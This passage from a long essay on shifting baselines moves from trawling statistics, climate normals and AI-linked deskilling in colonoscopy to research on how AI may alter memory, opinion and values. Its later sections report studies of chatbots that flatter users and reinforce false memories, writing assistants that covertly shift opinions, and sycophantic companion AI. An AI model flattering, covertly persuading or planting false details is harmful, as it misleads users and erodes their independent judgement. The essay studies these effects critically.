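(The 1903 figure combines the published declines for 1903–1982 and 1983–2007.) The fleet of 1889 caught 17 times as much per unit of power as the fleet of 2007 (a 94 per cent decline), while the fleet of 1903 caught only about nine times as much (an 89 per cent decline). Starting the record in 1903 instead of 1889 would therefore hide almost half of the original abundance. The zoologist Walter Garstang had noticed the fall by 1900, when he calculated that landings per unit of power had dropped by around 39 per cent in ten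 years even as total landings rose.

The 5 per cent figure is low partly because most of the decline had already happened by 1983, and partly because the index no longer tracked the size of fish stocks. The European Common Fisheries Policy introduced catch limits that year, and Thurstan and colleagues argue that politicians kept landings up by setting quotas 25 to 35 per cent above the levels scientists advised.

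The index was also misleading between the wars, for a different reason. Boats began fishing in the Arctic and off West Africa, where stocks were still plentiful, so landings per unit of power rose and stayed higher until the late 1950s. The rise did not mean there were more fish in the seas around Britain.

The long decline is hard to doubt, because official figures for landings per 100 hours of trawling, available from 1924 to 1982, follow nearly the same trend, as do the Scottish data. The exact figure of 94 per cent is less certain because it depends on estimates of how much better each generation of boats was at catching cod. 1889 is also a late baseline, since complaints about declining stocks had already led to a Royal Commission in 1863.

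Natural records sometimes go back further than written ones. Fish ear bones grow in layers, and the chemistry of each layer reflects the water the fish lived in at the time. *Overcoming Shifting Baselines* (Lilkendey, Hegg and colleagues, 2025) compared 63 ear bones of New Zealand snapper from old Māori rubbish heaps with 20 from 1975 and 130 from recent catches. Over 800 years, the snapper had moved from estuaries to saltier water. The researchers link the move to New Zealand's industrialisation in the nineteenth century, but they had no ear bones between the eighteenth century and 1975, so the timing is uncertain. The bones also can't show how many snapper there were.

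### Official baselines that move

Officials often use only the recent part of a long record. In 2009 the European Commission used data that went back 20 to 40 years to judge whether fish stocks were overfished. *Conservation targets in marine protected area management suffer from shifting baseline syndrome*, the study behind the Dogger Bank example, found that recent data often determine the objectives for protected areas too.

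Meteorologists regularly update their baseline. A climate normal is a 30-year average that forecasters use when they call a month warmer or wetter than usual. The World Meteorological Organization asks countries to recalculate their normals every ten years, and the current period is 1991–2020. Recent figures are more useful to a farmer choosing a crop or an engineer designing a drain. But the organization keeps 1961–1990 as a fixed reference for measuring long-term climate change.

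Suppose a place has warmed steadily by 0.03°C a year since 1961. In 2020, forecasters who use the 1981–2010 normal report a temperature 0.74°C above normal. In 2021, they switch to the 1991–2020 normal and report 0.47°C above normal, although the place has warmed slightly. Against the 1961–1990 normal, the figure for 2021 is about 1.4°C. All three figures are correct, but a reader who sees only the first two could think the place had cooled.

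The International Union for Conservation of Nature's Red List of threatened species also has a moving baseline. One of its criteria is how far a population has declined over the past ten years or three generations, whichever is longer. To count as vulnerable, the lowest of the threatened categories, a species must usually have declined by at least 30 per cent.

If an animal has a generation length of five years and its numbers fall by 2 per cent a year, it loses 26 per cent over three generations. It therefore never qualifies under this criterion, even after a century, when its numbers have fallen by 87 per cent. The fisher with 20 years of memory missed the decline for the same reason. The criterion still suits the Red List's purpose, which is to assess the risk of extinction, because a species that declined long ago but is now stable may be in little danger. The steadily declining animal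 would eventually qualify under other criteria, such as a very small population. But people who treat the list as a measure of how much nature has been lost will underestimate the loss.

### Whether the lake froze

Even a complete record may fail to impress people who look at it. Grace Liu, then an undergraduate at Princeton, searched old local newspapers for reports of when the town's Lake Carnegie had frozen. The papers had covered the ice because people wanted to skate, and so had accidentally kept a climate record. According to Princeton University (2021), Liu compared the lake with 19 others around the world that freeze only in some years, and found that they too were freezing less often.

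This led to a set of experiments on how to display slow change, which Liu and colleagues published as *Binary climate data visuals amplify perceived impact of climate change* (2025). Participants read about a fictional town and saw either a graph of its winter temperatures or a chart showing whether its lake had frozen each year. The researchers matched the strength of the trend in the two sets of data, then asked participants how much climate change had affected the town.

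Among 799 people, those who saw the lake chart perceived a larger impact than those who saw the temperature chart, by 0.40 standard deviations (95 per cent confidence interval 0.26 to 0.54), a moderate effect for a change of graph. If the ratings follow a bell curve, a random person from the lake group would give a higher rating than a random person from the temperature group about 61 per cent of the time. *Informing the Boiling Frog*, the researchers' own account, also found the effect with real temperature and lake data. PreventionWeb's *How clear and simple data visualizations bring climate crisis home* reports over 2,000 participants across all the experiments.

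In follow-up experiments with 398 people, those who saw yes-or-no data about the lake were more likely to report a sudden shift than those who saw temperature data, and they agreed more closely on the year it happened. The researchers call this shift an illusion because the underlying trend was gradual. The lake group even thought the temperature had changed more than the temperature group did. People who saw the lake chart may therefore have been more alarmed without being more accurate. The experiments did not test whether seeing the chart changed how people acted.

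Another weakness of yes-or-no records is that they register change only near the threshold. Suppose a lake freezes whenever the average winter temperature is below zero, and winters vary around their long-term average with a standard deviation of 1.5°C. If that long-term average rises from −1°C to +1°C, the share of winters in which the lake freezes falls from 75 to 25 per cent. If it rises from −6°C to −4°C, the lake still freezes almost every year, so the record does not show the warming. Records of dates partly avoid this problem. EPA's *Climate Change Indicators* reports that spring thaws on some lakes have moved up to 24 days earlier since 1905, a change that would not appear in a chart of whether those lakes froze.

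### Doctors before and after AI

Researchers have used old medical results to check whether doctors get worse at a task once AI starts helping them with it. During a colonoscopy, a doctor searches the bowel with a camera for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can mark suspicious spots on the screen. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, examined records from four Polish centres that introduced such software at the end of 2021. The centres turned it on or off depending on the date, so the doctors still did some examinations without it.

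| Examinations | Number | Share in which the doctor found an adenoma or cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Unassisted, in the three months before AI | 795 | 28.4% |
| Unassisted, in the three months after | 648 | 22.4% |
| With AI, in the three months after | 734 | 25.3% |

If the centres had thrown away their results from before AI, the software would seem to have raised detection from 22.4 to 25.3 per cent. The earlier results suggest that doctors with AI did no better than they used to do alone, and may have done slightly worse, though that difference is not statistically significant. Budzyń and colleagues think randomised trials could have exaggerated the benefit of AI, because they compare assisted with unassisted examinations, and using AI may make doctors worse at the unassisted ones.

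The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and Budzyń and Romańczyk told GI & Hepatology News that they had not expected so large a drop. But other things besides AI changed between the two short periods the study compared. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme in January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists, and total examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. The drop remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex, but they had no data on how long the doctors spent looking. The centres with the highest detection rates beforehand had the largest falls, possibly in part because those rates had been unusually high by chance. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination hardly changed.

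*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a Norwegian trial that found no lasting loss of skill. Thirteen doctors did 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, and then without it again. Experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3 per cent of examinations before AI and 27.2 per cent after its removal. Less experienced doctors improved from 31.9 to 39.5 per cent while they had AI. Their rate afterwards was 36.3 per cent, but it stayed above the starting rate mainly because doctors with low detection rates did few of the later examinations. When the researchers adjusted for differences between the doctors, the rate was about the same as at the start.

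Pedersen and colleagues suggest that both studies may be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, so they may have become less attentive without it, and this effect could wear off once the software is gone. The Norwegian study doesn't rule out a decline among experienced doctors, because its margin of error would allow a fall from 28 to about 23 per cent, nearly as large as the Polish one. A three-year study by Okumura and colleagues, which Pedersen and colleagues summarise, found no decline in unassisted detection after AI arrived, but doctors may have improved for other reasons over so long a period. It is too early to say that AI makes doctors worse at colonoscopy. The Polish study also used only examination records, so it can't show whether the doctors noticed any change in themselves.

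### Records of human influence

Hospitals had the earlier figures because they already counted adenomas to check the quality of their work. Few other kinds of work have such a count. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues say in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that a gradual loss of human influence is hard to measure, partly because many of the social systems involved have no outside reference points.

Labour's share of national income is one long-running record. Kulveit and colleagues put it at around 60 per cent in the United States for over a century. Some official measures have fallen since about 2000, well before today's AI, and the figure depends on choices such as how statisticians split the income of the self-employed between labour and capital. A fall would not prove that people had lost influence to AI, because the money might go to human shareholders. People could also lose influence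 while the share stayed stable, for example if a bank paid its loan officers the same salaries while they went from judging each application themselves to approving whatever the software recommended.

Time-use surveys, in which people keep a diary of their day, go back to the 1960s in the United States and several other countries. They can show whether people spend less time at work or with friends, but the loan officer would write "work" in both cases. Public records of decision-makers have the same limitation. They list the ministers, judges and directors who are formally responsible, and those names would stay the same if AI systems made most of the decisions. Like the trawlers' total landings, these records can hold steady because the tools have improved.

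Kulveit and colleagues propose several new measures. For some of them, researchers could still work out the level before modern AI:

| Proposed measure | Level before modern AI |
|---|---|
| AI's share of GDP, separate from labour and capital | Close to zero |
| Share of major company decisions made mainly by AI | Close to zero |
| Share of widely consumed content made mainly by people | Nearly all of it |
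| Complexity of legislation, as a sign of whether people can understand it | Researchers can calculate it from old laws |
| How well voting and other democratic mechanisms influence outcomes | Old polls and policies give a partial answer |

The measures that start near zero are easy to compare with the past, but they track how much AI is present rather than what people have lost. A doctor who uses AI for every examination might still overrule it whenever it is wrong. Kulveit and colleagues consider it an open research question how to distinguish AI that helps people from AI that displaces them.

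Most of the more informative qualities seem to lack long records from before AI. These include how carefully people check advice before accepting it, how much officials understand of what they sign, and how well adults do their jobs without help. Supervised school exams provide decades of results for unassisted reading and mathematics, but most professions have nothing similar. *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) describes a US survey in which 77 per cent of physicians worried about losing skills by relying too much on AI. To find out whether this has happened, a physician needs a result from before they began relying on AI.

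Researchers can recover some of this later by comparing the reasoning in court rulings, letters and government memos across decades, much as Liu used old newspapers. But nobody can go back and test how well an accountant worked alone in 2015. Employers could test staff without AI from now on, but in Poland the unassisted examinations after AI arrived were a poor guide to how doctors had performed before it. Where AI is already in common use, tests that start now will miss whatever people have already lost, as the trawling statistics missed the years before 1889, though they would still show far more than tests that start decades later.

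## How AI systems could alter what people remember and compare against

The harbour ledger is a useful check on the old fisher's memory only because the two are independent. But if the fisher asks a chatbot what the catch used to be, and the harbour office uses the same chatbot to summarise its old ledgers, both may end up with the same wrong figure. AI could also shift people's baselines without altering any records, by changing what they remember, what they think or which words sound ordinary to them. Researchers have tested some of these effects on individuals, mostly within an hour or a week, but the effects on whole societies are still largely conjecture.

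### False memories

Leading questions can create false memories. Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories*, tested whether a chatbot makes the problem worse. They showed 200 people a silent security video of an armed robbery at a shop. A quarter of them went straight to a memory test. The rest first answered 25 yes-or-no questions, five of which were misleading. One of these mentioned the car the robbers had arrived in, although they had come on foot.

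Some people answered these questions on an online form, others typed their answers to a scripted chatbot, and the rest talked to a chatbot running on a language model. The researchers had told the language-model chatbot to agree with people's answers and reinforce them. If someone accepted the false detail about the car, this chatbot praised their attention and said more about the car. The table shows how many of the five false details people then remembered as real.

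| How people answered the questions | Same day | One week later |
|---|---|---|
| No leading questions | 10.8% | 20.4% |
| Online form | 21.6% | 29.2% |
| Scripted chatbot | 26.8% | 28.4% |
| Chatbot that agreed and elaborated | 36.4% | 36.8% |

A week later, people who had talked to the agreeable chatbot had no fewer false memories, and they were still more confident in them than the comparison group was in its own. But the gap in false memories between the two groups shrank from about 26 to 16 percentage points because the comparison group made more mistakes. That group may have picked up some false details from the memory test. The chatbot was also set up to flatter witnesses, so its effect may be quite different from that of chatbots in ordinary use.

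Photographs can correct a faulty memory, as the dock pictures from Key West could, but only if they are genuine. In *Synthetic Human Memories*, Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues (2024) showed 200 people 24 pictures, then showed them the set again after a two-minute break. For some groups, AI had altered 12 of the pictures, for example by adding a military vehicle or removing signs of melting ice. When asked about the originals, people who had seen the altered pictures gave false answers about 31 per cent of the details, compared with 19 per cent for people who had seen the originals twice. The figure was 39 per cent when AI had also turned the altered pictures into short videos.

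Changes to the surroundings, such as the ice, matter most for environmental baselines. False answers about these rose from 10 to 25 per cent with altered pictures and to 33 per cent with videos. Everyone had seen a label saying that AI had enhanced the second set. The label did not prevent the errors, but the study can't show whether it reduced them, because every group saw it. The researchers tested people in the same session, so some may have mixed up two versions they had seen minutes apart.

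A chatbot can also mislead people by mixing false details with true ones. For *Slip Through the Chat* (2025), Pataranutaporn and colleagues gave 180 people a news article, followed by nothing, an AI summary or a discussion with a chatbot. Some of the summaries and chatbots included false details. Hedrih's *Conversational AI can increase false memory formation by injecting slight misinformation* (2026) reports that people who talked to the misleading chatbot had the most false memories and the fewest correct ones. The evidence on misleading summaries is less clear. The abstract of *Slip Through the Chat* says they increased false memories, but Hedrih says the difference from the comparison group could have been chance. Each group had only 36 people, and the researchers tested them straight away.

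People who had talked to the misleading chatbot were also the least confident in what they remembered, whereas Chan's agreeable chatbot had made people more confident in their false memories. Some users of the misleading chatbot may have sensed that something was wrong, or the difference may have come from praise, since only Chan's chatbot was set up to reinforce people's answers.

None of these experiments tested the kind of memory that a baseline usually depends on. Fishers with twenty years of experience may be much harder to mislead about their catches than someone is about a short video they watched once. A young person asking about the years before they were born has no memories to contradict a false account, but if they accept it, they have formed a mistaken belief rather than a false memory.

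### Whose idea it was

People may also forget how much of their own work AI did. In *The AI Memory Gap*, Zindulka, Goller and colleagues (2025) asked 184 people to think of solutions to problems such as plastic waste in the ocean, and then write a sentence about each solution. A chatbot helped with half of the ideas and half of the sentences. A week later, the researchers asked them where each idea and sentence had come from.

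| Idea | Sentence | Correct about the source of the idea | Average confidence, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | Alone | 92.4% | 85 |
| With chatbot | Alone | 37.7% | 80 |
| Alone | With chatbot | 64.0% | 80 |
| With chatbot | With chatbot | 79.3% | 79 |

When the chatbot had helped with the idea but the person had written the sentence alone, people did worse than chance at identifying who had come up with the idea. They mostly recognised the ideas, so they must often have claimed the chatbot's ideas as their own. Yet they were almost as confident as people who had done everything themselves. They also credited the chatbot with many ideas they had thought of alone.

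Part of this pattern may come from guessing. Someone who recognises their own sentence might assume the idea was theirs too, which would be right in the first row of the table and wrong in the second. The 92.4 per cent figure therefore probably overstates how well people remember their own ideas, though the same guess would still mislead people outside the laboratory.

This kind of confusion could hide a loss of skill, because people who mistake the chatbot's ideas for their own may not notice that they are having fewer themselves. Most people have no old results to check, unlike the hospitals in the Polish colonoscopy study. Loss of skill and loss of memory could also go together. *ChatGPT acts as a “cognitive crutch” that weakens memory, new research suggests* (Dolan, 2026) describes an experiment in which students who studied with AI tended to remember less of the material weeks later.

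### Opinions that move without a push

AI can affect what people think now as well as what they remember. In an early experiment by Maurice Jakesch, more than 1,500 people wrote a paragraph on whether social media is good for society. *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (Waldron, 2023) reports that people given a biased writing assistant took its side in their paragraphs twice as often as people who wrote without one. Significantly more of them also said that they agreed with that side.

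Jakesch, Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues followed this up with two experiments on 2,582 people, published as *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*. In the first, as Dolan (2026) describes in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*, people wrote about standardised testing in schools while an assistant suggested phrases in favour of it. They could accept a suggestion by pressing a key. Afterwards, their opinions were almost half a point closer to the assistant's position, on a five-point scale, than those of people who wrote alone. Reading the same arguments as a list shifted opinions less. Opinions shifted even among the roughly 30 per cent who never accepted a suggestion.

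The second experiment is stronger evidence because the researchers had asked people for their opinions weeks earlier. People wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. The opinions of those with a biased assistant shifted towards its position, while the opinions of those without one did not change.

Few people noticed the bias in the AI's autocomplete suggestions. According to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, about three-quarters called the suggestions reasonable and balanced, and most denied that the assistant had influenced them. The researchers warned some people about the bias beforehand and told others straight afterwards, but their opinions shifted just as much, so knowing about a bias may not be enough to resist it.

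These experiments measured opinions soon after people finished writing. Participants may have wanted to agree with what they had just written, and could have returned to their old opinion by the next day. The experiments also don't show whether people forgot what they used to think, which would be closer to personal amnesia. Researchers could test this by asking people to recall the answer they gave before using the assistant. If people moved from 2 to 2.5 but remember always having been at 2.5, they have lost their old opinion as a baseline.

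AI may have a similar effect on people who are only reading. *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025) describes an experiment with 2,004 people. Those who saw an AI summary in mock search results reported opinions closer to the summary's position than those who saw none. Summaries at the top of the page shifted opinions more than those in the middle. People could see the summary but may not have known it had changed their minds.

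Mor Naaman, who worked on the writing experiments, told Science News that 20,000 people in Pennsylvania would be enough to change an election. That may be true, but the experiments did not measure votes, and the researchers deliberately biased the assistants. In ordinary life, different assistants might influence people in different directions, and friends and news outlets could counter that influence.

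### Texts that grow more alike

Writing assistants can also make people's texts more similar. Liapis and Panagopoulos (2026) summarise several experiments in *Technohybridism*. In one, stories written with ideas from AI were rated more creative but were more like one another. In another, AI suggestions moved Indian participants' writing towards Western styles.

A writer is unlikely to notice the loss of variety, because it shows up only when somebody compares many texts. Each writer could think their own story had improved. Writers might notice more if they reflected carefully on how they wrote. For *Reactive Writers* (2026), researchers interviewed 19 people about writing with an opinionated assistant while showing them replays of their own sessions. Like the ledger, a replay can correct a person's memory, but it covers only their own work, so it can't show them that others are writing the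 same thing.

Some of chatbots' vocabulary has probably spread to human speech. "Delve", a word that ChatGPT favours, became more common in scientific abstracts soon after ChatGPT's release, but AI could have written it there without changing anyone's own vocabulary. *Empirical evidence of Large Language Model's influence on human spoken communication* (2024) reports the same pattern in 360,445 academic talks on YouTube. Because speakers often read talks from a script, the researchers also examined 1.4 million podcast episodes. Liapis and Panagopoulos report that words typical of chatbots have become more common in unscripted speech, and that people in an experiment picked up a chatbot's word choices after brief exposure.

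The experiment shows that people can learn words from a chatbot, but it can't show how much of the change in everyday speech comes from chatbots, because nobody can observe how people would have talked without them. *Model Misalignment and Language Change* (2025) found only a moderate shift, which affected some of the words and was weaker in speech than in writing. The paper notes that some words may have been rising anyway, and that chatbots may have learned to overuse them for that reason. In that case, AI would have sped up a change that had already begun.

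People do sometimes notice such changes. After "delve" became widely known as a sign of ChatGPT, its use in scientific abstracts fell markedly, probably because authors began to choose and edit AI text more carefully. They may have kept using AI just as much, so people noticing the word made it a worse measure of AI use.

### The shared record

The written record can lose value as a baseline if nobody can tell which parts of it came from people. Liapis and Panagopoulos cite the following estimates of how much text AI had helped to write:

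| Kind of text | Period | Estimated AI involvement |
|---|---|---|
| Biomedical abstracts | 2024 | At least 13.5% of abstracts |
| Peer reviews for several major AI conferences | 2023–2024 | 6.5–16.9% of the text |
| United Nations press releases | Late 2024 | About 14% of the text |
| Corporate press releases | Late 2024 | Up to 24% of the text |

These figures are two years old and cover only a few kinds of document, so they can't be applied to the internet as a whole. They also include text that people wrote and AI only edited, which may be accurate.

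The figure for abstracts comes from comparing how often certain words appear with how often earlier trends predict they would. Suppose a word would have appeared in 1 per cent of abstracts but now appears in 5 per cent. AI was then probably used in at least 4 per cent of abstracts, and possibly in many more that don't contain the word. The method works only because there is plenty of text from before chatbots. It becomes less reliable as people start using the same words unaided, which inflates the estimate, or remove them from AI text, which lowers it.

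A text's accuracy matters more for a baseline than who wrote it, but even an accurate chatbot can leave people with a late baseline. Asked how far Britain's trawl fishery had declined by 2007, it could correctly answer 5 per cent or 94 per cent, depending on whether it started from 1983 or 1889. A test that only marks answers right or wrong would miss this difference. Researchers would also need to ask open questions and record which starting date the chatbot used and whether it mentioned that earlier figures exist.

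Errors and omissions could build up if developers train later models on the output of earlier ones. Liapis and Panagopoulos summarise experiments in which models trained indiscriminately on AI text lost the rarest parts of the original data, a problem known as model collapse. A baseline can depend on rare material, such as Pauly's anecdotes about huge fish.

A rare account can vanish by chance, without anyone lying or deciding that it is unimportant. Suppose 1 in 100 texts about a bay mentions that it was once full of cod. A new collection copies 100 texts at random from the old one, allowing repeats, and the next copies 100 from that in the same way. There is a 37 per cent chance (0.99^100) that the first copy contains no mention of the cod, and once the account is gone, no later copy can bring it back. After ten rounds, the chance that it has disappeared is more than 80 per cent.

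Real training is more complicated, and developers can avoid the problem. Another study in the same summary found no collapse when AI text was added to the original data instead of replacing it. In the example, anyone who keeps the first collection can still find the cod in it.

### A theory of how small changes add up

Liapis and Panagopoulos propose that AI could change a society's language even if nobody trained a model on AI text, through a process they call recursive semantic normalisation. A model learns from what people have written and suggests new wording, which people accept, edit or reject. What they keep becomes part of the language others encounter, and a phrase may start to seem correct once it is familiar. For example, a school might copy AI phrases into its marking guide and then mark down students who write differently.

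Liapis and Panagopoulos describe their paper as conceptual. Its closest link to creeping normality is the claim that changes too small to notice can accumulate. If phrases typical of AI replaced 2 per cent of the remaining original phrasing in some kind of document each year, about half of the original phrasing would be gone after 35 years, by the same arithmetic as for the shrinking fish stock. But AI models change every few months, and people can tire of a phrase, as they did with "delve".

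The theory also suggests that the source of a change would be hard to trace. Once someone uses a phrase from an AI in conversation, listeners treat it as that person's own, and the speaker may no longer know where it came from. Zindulka's experiment makes this plausible for ideas too.

Liapis and Panagopoulos judge that there is substantial evidence that AI has affected which words people use. The evidence that it changes how people frame or argue about a subject comes from short experiments, and there is none yet that it has changed the concepts a society uses. A change in concepts would matter more here than a harmless change in word choice, such as saying "delve" more often, because a society that no longer has a word for a kind of fish, or a kind of freedom, might find it harder to notice that the thing has gone.

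### Using AI to recover the past

AI could also restore a baseline. Software that reads old handwriting and searches millions of pages could find many more neglected records like the British trawling statistics and the newspaper reports of ice on Lake Carnegie. A chatbot could tell a young fisher who asks, but would never visit an archive, how big cod used to be.

A chatbot can protect an individual's memory, according to an experiment by Dando and Adam (2025), *Collecting initial accounts using ChatCharlie chatbot improves eyewitness memory*. Ninety people acted as witnesses to an event. Ten minutes later, a third of them answered brief questions from a chatbot, a third answered an interviewer, and the rest did neither. In a full interview a week later, the chatbot group recalled an average of 57 correct details, compared with 52 for the interviewer group and 38 for the rest. The chatbot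 group did not make significantly more errors.

The chatbot worked by getting people to recall the event early, which strengthens memory. Unlike Chan's chatbot, it did not give them false details or praise their answers. The same approach might help with baselines. A chatbot could ask fishers each year what they caught and how the sea looked, and save their answers for people who start fishing 30 years from now. The saved answers would be more useful than the improved memories because they would outlast the people who gave them.

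Errors in recovered records could be worse than gaps, because they would look like evidence. If a smudged entry in the ledger could be read as either 100 or 40 baskets, a program that favours the more typical figure might choose 40. Over many pages, such errors would erase the decline the ledger would otherwise show. Archivists can guard against this by keeping images of the pages, having people transcribe a random sample, and checking whether the program's errors are mostly in one direction.

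People could also keep better records of AI's part in their work. Zindulka and colleagues describe HaLLMark, a writing tool that stores a writer's prompts and what the AI contributed, so the writer can later check whether an idea was theirs.

### What a test of a whole society would need

To show that AI has shifted a society's baseline, researchers would need to know what people believed about the past before they used AI, what they believe now, and what the past was really like. They would also need a comparison group, because beliefs about the past also change for other reasons, such as the deaths of people who remember it.

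Suppose two similar fishing towns each caught 100 baskets of fish a day fifty years ago, according to their ledgers. Residents of each town now guess that the catch was 80 baskets, on average. One town's schools and harbour office then start using a chatbot for local history, and the other's do not. Five years later, the average guess is 65 in the first town and 75 in the second. The guess fell by 10 baskets more in the first town, and that difference is the estimated effect of the chatbot. If the chatbot had learned from the ledgers, the first town's guess might have risen to 95 instead.

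The estimate is right only if the two towns would otherwise have changed by the same amount. Liapis and Panagopoulos suggest studying language with similar comparisons between places or institutions that adopted AI at different times. They add that AI is probably not the cause of a change if the change began before people used AI, or if it appears equally where people use AI a lot and where they hardly use it.

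Good comparison groups may be hard to find. A study might compare a town where many people use chatbots with one where few do. But people who never use a chatbot still read text written with AI and talk to people who use it, so the effect could spread to the second town and make the difference look too small. If AI had changed what people remember and compare against equally in both towns, the study would find no effect.

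Researchers might also be able to study changes to the chatbots themselves. *Playing with the dials of belief* describes a hypothetical provider that makes its assistants more soothing in political conversations, which might leave people less angry about some injustices than others. This is conjecture, but if a provider made such a change on a known date, researchers could survey people before and after it. Outsiders currently know little about how providers choose these settings or how often they change them, so they may not learn of a change until it is too late to run the first survey.

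## Whether a change in values can be a decline nobody notices

A judgement that society has become worse depends on the values of whoever makes it, whereas a count of the fish in a harbour should be roughly the same whatever the counter's values. People's values may be part of what has changed, so if they no longer care about something they have lost, it is not obvious that they have failed to notice a decline.

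The young fisher would probably be dismayed to read the harbour's record of past catches, because he or she wants big catches as much as the old fisher does. The fall in catches is a decline by the young fisher's own values, and it goes unnoticed only because the young fisher doesn't know how large catches used to be. It is harder to say what has happened when people read the whole record, believe it and do not mind.

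### A contented country

Suppose that people in some country spend ten hours a week with friends. AI companions improve over the next sixty years, until people spend one hour a week with friends and fifteen with their companions. Nobody has forced or deceived them, the figures are public, and they are content. Each generation rates the two ways of life out of 10:

| | Life with human friends | Life with AI companions |
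|---|---|---|
| Earlier generation's rating | 8 | 3 |
| Later generation's rating | 4 | 8 |

The first steps in this direction are already visible. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports that 33 per cent of 2,028 British adults had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) describes a three-week trial with 1,364 Americans, some of whom discussed personal matters with an AI that affirmed their views. This group came to feel almost as well understood by the AI as by the people in their lives. They rated their real-world social interactions at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 among people who had talked to a neutral AI, although they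 spent no less time with others. The difference is small, but it looks like a change in adaptation level, in which an always sympathetic listener raises the standard for friends.

The example assumes that the later generation is content, which is less certain. Kirk and colleagues had people talk to an AI every weekday for four weeks, and varied how strongly it tried to form a relationship. At first, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the colder ones on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth session the gap was only 4 points. People also became sadder about conversations ending, especially in the last week, and the month of conversations had no discernible benefit for their psychological or social health. If people go on wanting companions that they enjoy less and less, the later generation may have reason to complain by its own values.

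Nobody would have to argue for the new values. Danaher and Sætra (2023), in *Mechanisms of Techno-Moral Change*, list six ways in which technology alters moral beliefs and practices. It can:

- add options
- change the cost of a decision
- enable new relationships
- change what people expect within relationships
- shift the balance of power between people
- change how people perceive a situation

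Several of these could work together in the example. A companion is available at three in the morning, so a friend who takes two days to reply may start to seem inconsiderate. The user can also switch the companion off, which isn't possible with a friend. The meaning of "friend" might change too, much as doctors developed the concept of brain death after ventilators could keep a body alive without a working brain. *Conceptual Mediation in Technomoral Change*, a reply to Danaher and Sætra, uses the brain death case to argue that concepts help determine a technology's moral effects.

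Danaher and Sætra describe social morality, meaning what people believe and practise, and take no position on whether moral truth changes. In one of their examples, contraception cut the yearly risk of unwanted pregnancy from over 85 per cent to under 5 per cent and helped make sex outside marriage widely acceptable. The mechanism is the same whether one thinks the new attitude is better or worse.

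### The earlier generation's values

The contented country has declined from 8 to 3 by the earlier generation's values. But the same standard would condemn many changes that people now regard as progress. Pleasants (2018) points out in *The Structure of Moral Revolutions* that many of our forebears believed a person's skin colour, gender or sexuality justified treatment that people now widely recognise as cruel and unjust. A slaveholder in 1800 who thought slavery was part of the proper order of society would have seen abolition as a moral decline as well as a financial loss.

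Enslaved people belonged to the earlier generation too, and they knew slavery was wrong without learning it from a later morality. So "the earlier generation's values" often means the values of those with the power to get them recorded. The average rating of 8 for life with human friends could likewise hide a lonely minority who would have rated it 2 and welcomed a companion.

The earlier generation could try to prevent the change by passing its values on more forcefully. Rini (2015), in a guest post on the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel's blog, considers whether one generation should use new technology to shape the morals of the next. One reason to do so is that some moral projects, such as ending racism, take several generations. However, people should be very confident in their values before they limit how later generations can revise them, and those who control the technology may use it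 to protect their own position. Rini was writing mainly about gene editing and the design of institutions, but this last concern also applies to AI companions. If companies profit from making people prefer AI companions, a government that does nothing lets those companies shape the next generation's values.

### The later generation's values

Life has improved from 4 to 8 by the later generation's values. The problem with this standard is that any change counts as an improvement if it also makes people like the result.

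Jon Elster's *Sour grapes* (1982), about how people's circumstances shape what they want, describes a similar conflict over the Industrial Revolution. If people before industrialisation preferred their own society, and people afterwards preferred theirs and wanted still more industry, we cannot tell from preferences alone which society was better.

One way out is to compare how satisfied each generation is with its own life. In the contented country both ratings are 8, so by this measure there has been no decline. But this assumes that an 8 means the same to both generations, an assumption Stevens questioned in the case of people calling weights "heavy". Elster also thinks satisfaction is the wrong measure. He argues that even if industrialisation made people want more than they could get, and so left them less satisfied than their grandparents, they were better off in another way, because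 they no longer limited their wants to what a poor society could offer.

People can also approve of every step in a change that leaves them worse off by their own values. Elster borrows an example from the economist von Weizsäcker, given here with larger numbers. Someone has 2 units of one good and 6 of another, and always wants more of whichever they have less of. They swap (2, 6) for (3, 2), then for (1, 3), then for (1.5, 1). Each swap raises the scarcer good by half and cuts the other by two-thirds, so every two swaps halve their holdings of both, and ten swaps leave them with a thirty-second of what they started with.

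This is a pure case of creeping normality. People would notice the decline if they compared the present with the starting point, because anyone who wants either good would prefer the original amounts. People in the contented country do make that comparison, and they still prefer the present.

### Learning to want less

In Aesop's fable, a fox that cannot reach some grapes decides they are sour. Elster calls this an adaptive preference, one that people form without realising it because they cannot have the alternative. The fox dislikes the grapes only because it cannot get them, so its dislike hardly justifies keeping them out of reach. Yet if satisfying wants were all that mattered, keeping them out of reach would do the fox no harm.

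The economist Amartya Sen made a similar argument about poverty. LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences*, by Ingrid Robeyns, quotes Sen's remark that someone who is hungry, homeless and ill can still rate as happy after learning to have "realistic" desires. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum adds that injustice, ignorance and unreflective habit can stop people from wanting things important for a good life. This is the best argument that a society can decline without complaint, because contentment produced by deprivation is not evidence that people have lost nothing.

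Whether this applies to the contented country depends on why people prefer companions. If friends became hard to find because everyone else was at home with a companion, and people then decided that friendship was tiresome anyway, they resemble the fox. Elster's test is whether people are free to do otherwise and know that they are. If friends are still easy to find, the preference for companions is not adaptive in this sense, although it could still come from addiction or a company's manipulation.

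People might also have learned from experience that they like companions better. Elster suggests distinguishing learning from habit by looking at what happens when people return to their old situation. If they spent a year among friends and came to prefer that again, their preference for companions was probably habit. If they still wanted their companions, they may have learned that they like them better, though addiction can also persist after a return.

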